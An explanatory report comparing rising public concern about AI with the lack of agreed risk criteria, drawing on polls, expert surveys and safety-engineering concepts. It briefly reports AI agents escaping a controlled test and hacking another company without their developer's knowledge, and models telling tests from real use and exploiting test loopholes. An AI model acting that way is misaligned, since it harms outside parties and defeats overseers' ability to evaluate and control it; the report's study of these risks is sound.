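# Public fear of AI and the search for shared ways to assess its risks

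## What are risk criteria, and how do they differ from fear?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning about artificial intelligence (AI). *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, who shared that award and led AI research at Meta, had not signed when the statement came out.

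The sentence gives no probability, no way to measure the danger, and no level of danger that would require action, so a reader can share the worry but has no way to check it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, told Roose that the statement was kept short to unite experts who disagree about the specific risks or the remedies. He gave Meyer (2023) a blunter reason in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, saying that in a longer text "people might object to small details".

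The sentence succeeded in gathering signatures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, also signed, and explained why in Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*. He wrote that the sentence sounds true both to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control and to someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default. The leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, holds the second view and puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could have signed the same sentence in good faith.

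It is also easy to read too much into the sentence, which calls the risk a priority without estimating its size. Someone could rank a danger beside nuclear war because it is equally likely, or because it is less likely but badly neglected. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) nonetheless put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and the release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans called AI a threat to humanity's future. Presented together, expert worry and public worry reinforce each other, but the release includes no estimate of the danger from anyone.

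Warnings since then have often kept this form. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, who spoke in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and a "meaningful risk" could be 2% or 40%.

Public concern about AI has risen sharply, and arguments about it often confuse three questions: how worried people are, how dangerous AI is, and whether there is an agreed way to assess that danger. Surveys can answer only the first. Public concern here means how much people say in surveys that AI worries them, which is not an estimate of probability. Someone who ticks "very concerned" may think disaster unlikely but find even a 1% chance intolerable, while someone who ticks "somewhat concerned" may think large job losses are nearly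 certain. Risk criteria concern the third question, and they come from a much older field than AI.

### Hazard, risk and criteria

Suppose a solvent leaks from an old factory into the groundwater under a town. The solvent is a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, borrows much of its vocabulary from safety engineering, including the usual definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm." Whether the solvent hurts anyone depends on how much of it reaches the taps, how much water people drink, and for how many years. Likelihood is the chance that a harm occurs, and severity is how bad it would be, which might be a week of nausea or a fatal cancer. The risk from the leak is the whole set of possible harms, each with its likelihood and severity.

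The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, takes the same approach. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, uses a wider definition in its general guidelines, *Risk management* (2018), also known as ISO 31000. There, risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. Under that definition, a company could list a delayed product launch and a death in the same risk register. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) adopt ISO's general sequence of steps but prefer the narrower definition in its safety guide, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns the probability and severity of harm to people.

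ISO allows likelihood to be subjective and described in general terms rather than as a number. "Meaningful risk" therefore counts as a statement of likelihood, but nobody can compare it with anything.

When probability and severity both have numbers, the simplest way to combine them is expected harm, which is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. Suppose one plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills ten people, and another has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of an accident that kills ten thousand. Both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year. Plenty of people would still object far more to the second plant, and the calculation doesn't show that they are wrong. The problem is worse with extinction, because the severity is so great that expected harm depends almost entirely on the probability, which experts dispute.

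Risk assessment means identifying possible harms, estimating their likelihood and severity, and judging them against criteria. ISO calls these steps identification, analysis and evaluation. In the town, officials would list the illnesses the solvent can cause, estimate how many residents will get them at the concentration in the pipes, and compare the result with a limit.

That last step needs a limit to compare with. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) repeats ISO's wording for *risk criteria*: "Terms of reference against which the significance of a risk is evaluated." These can come from an organisation's own objectives or from laws and standards. *Risk assessment process*, a chapter in an Australasian workplace safety textbook from the CAUL OER Collective, describes criteria more plainly, as helping to answer the question "How safe is safe enough".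 In the ISO sequence, people define the criteria before they assess the risk. This order matters because an official who picks the limit after seeing the test results can choose one that the water already meets.

According to the textbook, boards and directors sometimes refuse to write risk criteria down because they fear that somebody will later point to the document and say they were willing to accept a given amount of harm to people. AI companies presumably have the same fear. It is more comfortable to publish "We take safety seriously" than "we accept a one-in-a-million chance per year of a thousand deaths", though only the second statement would let an outsider check whether the company has kept to its own terms.

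Better science can't supply the criteria by itself either. Under an Australian definition in Fraunhofer's *Risk Criteria*, they relate quantitative estimates to value judgments about how significant a risk is. A toxicologist might tell the town that a certain concentration will cause one extra cancer for every hundred thousand residents, but the town has to decide whether that is too many.

### Four levels of agreement

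A limit on the solvent works only if people have settled four separate questions. The same four arise with AI, and disputes that seem to be about "AI risk" in general often concern only one of them.

| Level | The town's water | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harms: which outcomes count | Cancer, kidney damage, perhaps a bad taste | Extinction, help with a biological weapon, biased decisions, lost jobs |
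| Measurement: how to find out how likely and how severe they are | Which taps to sample, how often, by what laboratory method | Which tests to run on a model, and how to get from a test score to a chance of harm |
| Limits: how much is acceptable | A maximum concentration | A maximum chance of a given loss, or an ability that no model may have without extra safeguards |
| Response: what must happen past the limit | Warn residents, filter the supply, close the well | Add safeguards, delay the release, stop training |

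Risk criteria can be simple. The workplace textbook gives the example of a building site where heavy objects may fall on workers' feet. The company accepts this risk as long as workers wear proper footwear, and anyone without it has to leave the site. This example covers all four levels, and the measurement is a visual check of workers' footwear.

The 2023 statement specifies only one entry in the table, under harms, and even that was disputed. The linguist Emily Bender replied that people should worry about the real harms that companies are doing in the name of AI. Meyer doubted the extinction risk but allowed that it might exist. His main complaint was that the statement left out slower damage, like that done by social media. Some of this criticism reflected disbelief about extinction, but much of it was about which harms belong on the list, and even a precise estimate of extinction risk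 would not have settled that disagreement.

An open letter from March 2023, organised by the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had the opposite gap. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers called for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models, but they had no shared limit that would trigger it. Sam Altman of OpenAI objected that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", which was a fair point about limits. Two months later he signed a statement that did not call for a pause. Meyer suspected that the statement's lack of detail attracted executives because it committed them to nothing. Hendrycks's explanation, that detail would have split the signatories, does not assume bad faith, and both could be true.

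Parties can agree on one level and still disagree on the next. Two companies could name the same harm, run the same test on the same model and get the same score, yet disagree about releasing it because one tolerates a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster and the other does not. Further testing would not settle that dispute. Two governments with identical limits could disagree just as strongly if each trusted a different test.

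### The terms that AI developers and testers use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The definition is relative, so a model can drop out of the category without changing when stronger ones arrive. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training computing power. In that account, the boundary also depends on the tools and permissions a model receives, so a model that can only write text may be classified differently once it has access to a company's servers.

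An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers mostly use evaluations to check whether a system has reached a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever ability causes it. In the town, a rule for any factory storing more than a certain volume of solvent would resemble a capability threshold, and a cap on the number of illnesses the solvent causes would resemble a risk threshold. Volume is much easier to measure than illnesses, but officials who check only volume will miss that a large, well-built tank may leak less than a small, rusty one.

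To estimate harm from what an AI system can do, an assessor needs a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the system could lead to a harm, with an estimate for each step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes such a model for misuse, meaning cases in which AI helps a person to do harm. The method starts from representative scenarios, separates the harm that people would cause without AI from the additional harm that AI makes possible, and uses indicators such as test scores to set the numbers in the model. The limit is set on expected harm. The calculation also includes safeguards, because the risk that matters is residual risk, which remains after they are in place.

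A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To write one, engineers identify the hazards, assess and control the risks, set an acceptable level of risk, and then use this work to justify the result. "Safe enough" has no meaning until somebody sets that level, so a safety case depends on risk criteria even if its writers never use the phrase.

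Most of these terms appear together in the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

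Three testing bodies come up often in this field. METR, an American nonprofit, measures how long and complex a task AI models can complete on their own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models and runs the secretariat for Bengio and colleagues' review. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, is the government's main point of contact with AI companies on testing and standards.

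### Two claims inside "fear outpaces measurement"

The statement that fear of AI outpaces the measurement of its risks contains two claims. The first is about opinion, and testing it requires surveying comparable groups of people with the same question over several years. The second is about method, specifically whether tests have improved and whether more of the people who matter now accept the same harms, measurements, limits and responses. The two trends have no common unit, so if concern rises by fifteen percentage points while three more companies adopt a risk threshold, we can't calculate which moved faster. Evidence could at most establish that concern has grown by a certain amount while agreement on the four levels remains incomplete.

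Companies now have more written risk policies than before, but these policies depend on tests that have become less reliable in some ways. Bengio and colleagues report that testing models before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In a foreword to the same review, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature".

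Even if both claims are true, the fear may or may not be justified. Suppose that, a year before any laboratory can test for the solvent, the town's residents notice an odd taste, and each month more of them say they are worried. This could happen whether the water was poisonous or harmless. Residents would therefore be wrong to cite the growing worry as proof of poison, and officials would be wrong to cite the missing test as proof that the water is fine.

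The official still has to decide whether to close the well. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI, which they call an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. If governments act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

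## How worried is the public about AI?

Since 2021, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, has asked adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021, 37% were more concerned and 18% were more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited.

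Nearly all of that rise happened within a year. The concerned share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew worded its question differently in 2021, giving a short definition first and asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs", so that year's figure is not quite comparable with the later ones.

Overall concern has hardly moved since 2023 because Democrats became more worried while Republicans became less so. Concern rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). It also rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a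 similar reversal in confidence that AI will act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the national figure stayed at 46%. Voters in both parties were judging the same technology, so some of these changes probably have little to do with its dangers.

Other pollsters have found different trends. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose from 44% in 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). Gallup (2026), which surveys Americans with Bentley University, found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults. The polls differ on when concern rose, but none of them shows Americans warming to AI in 2026.

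### Why the percentages differ so much

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five American surveys from 2026 for Our World in Data, a site that publishes research and data on global problems. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. Roser included only surveys that used probability samples, in which the pollster selects people at random. Quinnipiac called randomly generated telephone numbers. Pew, Gallup, Ipsos and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania used online panels whose members they had recruited at random, mostly by post.

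Polls differ widely on how many people are positive about AI. Gallup surveyed 3,270 adults in May and found that 9% were positive, the same share as Pew found. In Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, 34% were positive and 55% expected more harm than good. Ipsos polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post on 9–13 October, and 42% called AI good for society while 57% called it bad.

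Much of the gap comes from whether a survey offers a middle option. In Pew's June survey, 37% chose "equally concerned and excited". In the Ipsos poll, 99% chose a side, so people with mixed feelings must have chosen one too. In March, Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately and found 80% at least somewhat concerned and 35% excited. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults must have said they were both. Sound surveys can therefore support the claim that 52% of Americans are worried about AI or that 80% are.

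Offering "don't know" as an answer has a similar effect. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, only 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The other half were unsure or did not answer. In an Ipsos poll three weeks later, 57% called AI bad for society, but most of that difference is probably due to the available answers rather than a change in opinion.

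Poll results also depend on how pollsters recruit respondents. Roser left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because the people who sign up may differ from everyone else in ways that weighting does not correct. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its random panel the same question, 3% agreed. A published margin of error covers chance variation in a random sample, so it would not reveal this kind of distortion.

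### The polls of September and October 2026

Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development of advanced AI. Pollsters then asked Americans for their views on these events.

Public First, a London firm, polled 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. It found that 48% said AI is "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce risks, while 31% preferred to continue for the benefits, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September found that the public wants to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll,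 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, and 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published on 30 September, reports that 86% support requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% oppose it. This is more informative than the finding that 91% call it important for the country to establish guardrails, because the question mentions a drawback. In October, the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, found that 64% think AI is developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

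Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. Public First offered two positions, pausing and continuing, and 48% chose pausing. Quinnipiac offered four, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% wanted to slow down. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is continuing would presumably accept a milder option.

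The 86% who want independent standards may want quite different ones. Quinnipiac did not ask which harms the standards should cover or how much risk they should allow. The 30% who would stop until safety "can be evaluated" could also disagree about what would count as an evaluation.

The polls don't clearly show that the summer's events changed many minds. Negative views rose from 36% in August to 39% in September in Reuters/Ipsos polling, but each poll had a margin of error of 3 points, which makes the margin on the difference about 4 points, so the rise could be noise. On Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life, the figure was 55% in March and 53% in September. Still, 69% told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed the calls for a slowdown. People also seem to judge the warnings separately from the people who give them. About half of the Public First sample thought AI leaders who warn that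 the technology could kill humanity believe what they are saying, and 26% thought it was marketing. Yet 74% told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### What "73% concerned about human survival" means

The most alarming figure of the autumn came from a Quinnipiac question: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Roser restates the first two groups as 73% who "believe there is a risk" that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is fair if "a risk" means any chance above zero, but the answers don't show how large respondents think the chance is.

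Quinnipiac's finding that 73% of adults are concerned doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. If each concerned person put the chance at 1% and everyone else put it at zero, the average estimate would be 0.73%. If the concerned people put it at 50% instead, the average would be 36.5%, fifty times higher, but Quinnipiac would publish the same headline. Even two people who both say they are "very concerned" may have estimates as far apart as 1% and 50%. The words "could potentially" widen the range further, because someone can worry about a possibility while thinking it remote.

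Some evidence suggests that people differ widely in how dangerous they think AI is. In a survey conducted before August 2024, the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction before 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median, the estimate that splits the sample in half, was about 15%. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, but they show that one national average can include both a large group of near-sceptics and a large group of people who expect serious danger.

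Pollsters get very different results depending on how they ask about extinction. The October figure in the table comes from the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Poll | Task for the respondent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, US, September 2026 | Say how concerned you are about a threat to human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
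| Politico/Public First, US, September 2026 | Rate the risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate, made up of 26% "moderate", 20% "significant" and 17% "almost certain" |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, US, October 2026 | Rate the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list | 17% pick AI or robots |
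| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Name three likely causes of extinction, with no list | 9% name AI |

The last two rows are useful to compare with each other, but they differ from the other rows in country and date and measure rank rather than worry, so the table doesn't show a fall from 73% to 9%. Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults what was most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years and gave them three blank spaces to answer. Climate change came up in 58% of answers, nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in 42%, pandemics in 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events in 25%. AI came up in 9%, about the same as natural disasters.

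The share of people who chose AI from YouGov's list was nearly twice the share who wrote it in the blank spaces. Prompting doesn't raise every answer, since a smaller share chose climate change from the list (38%) than wrote it in. Most people filled all three blanks but seem to have picked only about two items from the list, which should have lowered every figure, yet the figure for AI was higher. Rethink Priorities speculates that people may find the idea plausible only once somebody raises it, or may already have it in mind but think it sounds silly.

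The 9% figure also has weaknesses. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take studies, and weighted the answers to match the British population. The survey is also from the summer of 2024, and a repeat after two years of news about AI might give a higher number. Still, the 9% is a useful corrective to the 73%, because someone can be sincerely concerned about a danger when a pollster describes it and not think about it again all week.

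### Which harms worry people most

Fewer Americans see a high risk of human extinction from AI than of harms such as hacking and job loss. When Ipsos asked Americans in October which outcomes carry a high risk as AI grows, 73% chose AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% the elimination of many jobs, 62% people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54% greater economic inequality, and 33% human extinction. "High risk" is ambiguous, though. Respondents who chose it for extinction may think extinction is likely, or may think it is unlikely but so terrible that the risk is still high.

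People worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. A CBS/YouGov poll found the same order. YouGov uses an opt-in panel and Quinnipiac dials random phone numbers, so their agreement makes the finding more credible. Still, most people in the CBS poll also feared that AI would act on its own to harm people, and about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The hacking item at the top of the Ipsos list could belong to either category, because a criminal might direct the attack or, as in OpenAI's case, the agents might carry it out without their developer's knowledge.

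Job loss is the most common everyday worry about AI. Pew found in June that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expect more. Quinnipiac's figure in March was 70%, up from 56% a year earlier. Fewer workers fear for their own jobs, but the share of employed Americans who worried that AI could make their job obsolete also rose, from 21% to 30%.

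The harms people emphasise vary by party. In the Ipsos poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of greater inequality, while 40% and 24% saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap in a September poll for The Economist, in which 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. However, majorities in both parties saw a high risk of hacking and lost jobs.

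### Use, benefits and personal experience

Many people who worry about AI also use it. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, according to Pew's June figures. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share who said they research topics with AI rose from 37% to 51% in the year to March 2026, and only 27% said they had never used AI.

People also rate AI's effect on themselves more highly than its effect on society. In an October Ipsos poll, 42% said AI was good for society, while 50% said it was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad for them. Strong views were mostly negative, with 15% saying AI was "extremely bad" for them and 3% "extremely good". The difference between the personal and social ratings suggests that much of the worry is about what people expect AI to do to the country, more than what it has done to them.

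Hopes for AI are highest in medicine. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans expected AI to help medical advances but harm education. CBS found similar hopes for medical discoveries in September 2026. People are less enthusiastic about using AI in treatment than in research. In March 2026 Quinnipiac found opinion split on AI in health care, and even when told that AI could outperform humans at reading medical scans, 81% preferred a combination of human and machine. Expectations for everyday convenience are modest. In an Ipsos poll, 34% saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, nearly the same as the share who saw a high risk of extinction.

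In the United States, people who use AI every day are less worried about it than other people, but worry does not fall steadily with use. In a Gallup poll that the New York Times covered, 68% of daily users said they were worried, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never tried AI, according to Cave in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*. People who dislike AI may also avoid using it every day, which could explain some of the difference. Rutgers put the worried share of daily users at 48%, twenty points below Gallup's figure.

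### Opinion outside the United States

Pew surveyed adults in 37 countries in 2026, mostly between February and May, on whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, or equally both. Across these countries, a median of 37% were more concerned than excited, and a median of 41% were equally concerned and excited. Israel was the only country where the excited outnumbered the concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). Concern had risen within a year in several countries, by 9 percentage points in Sweden, 8 in Poland, 7 in the Netherlands, 6 in Hungary and 4 in Australia.

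People in wealthier countries are somewhat more worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) found that a median of 40% were more concerned than excited across 18 high-income countries, against 31% across 18 middle-income ones. The gap is wider on jobs, with a median of 55% in the high-income countries expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs, against 36% in the middle-income ones. Part of that gap reflects uncertainty rather than optimism, because 34% in the middle-income countries were not sure. Search Engine Journal's *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* notes that a median of only 9% across all 37 countries expected more jobs.

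People can expect AI to cause harm without being mostly worried about it, so a poll that asks about only one of these can mislead. In South Korea, 76% expect AI to lead to job losses, tied with Australia at the top of Pew's ranking. Yet only 18% say they are more concerned than excited about AI, while 61% say they feel both equally.

Gallup's international survey, run with Microsoft and published in September 2026, had very different results. It also covered 37 countries, though not the same ones, with at least 1,000 people in each. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern. On average, 72% felt curious, happy or excited about AI and 41% felt worried, sad or angry, and positive feelings were more common in 34 countries. These shares add up to more than 100%, so many people reported both kinds of feeling, as in Quinnipiac's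 March poll. Gallup also counts curiosity as positive, although people can be curious about something that frightens them. Pew asked which feeling was stronger, which makes a finding of optimism less likely.

Countries in Gallup's survey differed widely, even allowing for the wording. The United States was the most concerned of the 37 countries, and only 36% of Americans saw AI as mostly helpful. In China, more than 90% believed it would mostly make daily life better, though people there may be more guarded with a pollster about a technology their government promotes. Companies in these two countries train almost all of the world's most-used AI models.

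## How far do experts agree about the danger?

Pollsters usually ask the public how worried they are about AI, while researchers who survey experts often ask how likely a catastrophe is. In surveys published in 2026, the median expert estimate of that probability ranged from 0.08% to 10%. Much of this range is due to the surveys asking about different catastrophes over different periods.

### What four surveys asked

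The most alarming headline finding comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Researchers at MIT questioned 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The panel included professors, policymakers, risk managers at large companies and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which panellists give their judgements separately, see how the group answered, and can then revise their own. The panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are.

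MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts very different harms as "catastrophic", such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something like privacy or democratic norms. The financial threshold is by far the easiest to reach. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, so five such years would pass $100 billion without any deaths. A panellist who expected AI to drive most online fraud could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe without considering extinction.

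MIT's percentages are also means. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the mean is 10%, even though none of them gave a number near it. The 18 risks overlap, so a reader can't combine them as if they were independent. A single AI-assisted attack on a power grid, for example, could count under "dangerous capabilities", "weapons and cyberattacks" and perhaps "security vulnerabilities". If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%.

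The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked its expert panel how likely it was that any single event would occur in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance at 62% by the end of 2050, but at most 25% by 2031. That is well below MIT's 85%, even though 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. MIT's high figures therefore probably partly reflect overlap between the risks, harms that neither kill people nor cost money, or a more worried panel.

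In the same survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much worse outcome, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert gave this a 0.08% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI by 2030 matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the median estimates were 1% and 10%.

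Members of the public also took part. They put the chance of the 50-death or $100 billion event by 2050 at 35%, compared with 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. This sample of the public gave the lowest estimate of the three groups, although most Americans tell pollsters that they are concerned about AI and human survival.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and its numbers are probably the most quoted in the field. Its fourth round, published in September 2026, used answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from a Hungarian business news site, reports that the group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. The survey's best-known question asks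 how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted from the 2023 round in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so when about half of a sample is at 10% or above, a few more respondents giving such answers can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had already found in 2023 that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. Opinion has probably become a little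 more pessimistic since then, but by much less than the doubling suggests.

Respondents in both rounds disagreed enormously. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that individual answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. The results also depend on who is surveyed. When researchers put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, the mean answer was 50.5%, presumably because people who attend such events are already worried. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it drew on.

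People also change the meaning of the 10% when they repeat it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, that the median view among these researchers was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". That leaves out disempowerment, which the figure also covers. A respondent who imagined people living comfortably under machines they could never overrule again would have counted towards the 10%.

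O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London deliberately avoided probabilities in their survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote something, 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Fewer people named existential risk (3.4%) than hype (5.1%). Alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want and remain under their authority, was named by 4.0%, and disempowerment by 1.0%. At most 8.4% named existential risk, alignment and control, or disempowerment, since some people may have been counted in more than one of these categories.

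Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, calls the result a corrective to media hype about extinction. It does suggest that AI researchers think about much more than extinction, but it doesn't contradict the 10% median. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, having already seen it happen. The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities. When they rated a list of scenarios, 83% found the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

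| Survey | Who answered | Outcome and deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 272 experts on AI risk and governance | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or similar intangible harm, by 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median of 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
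| AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio | Published AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median of 10%, mean of 18.3% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers, mid-2024 | The one thing that worries you most | 3.4% name existential risk |

All four teams collected their answers before OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had hacked another company. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 7.8% found it not at all plausible. The sample is small and the question differs from the earlier ones, so the poll can't show whether expert opinion changed over the summer.

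### Forecasters who argued and did not converge

AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the danger after hearing each other's arguments in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over several months, 80 experts on various global dangers and 89 superforecasters made predictions, read each other's reasoning and tried to change each other's minds, with prizes as an incentive. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The Institute defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, so the gap had little to do with vague wording.

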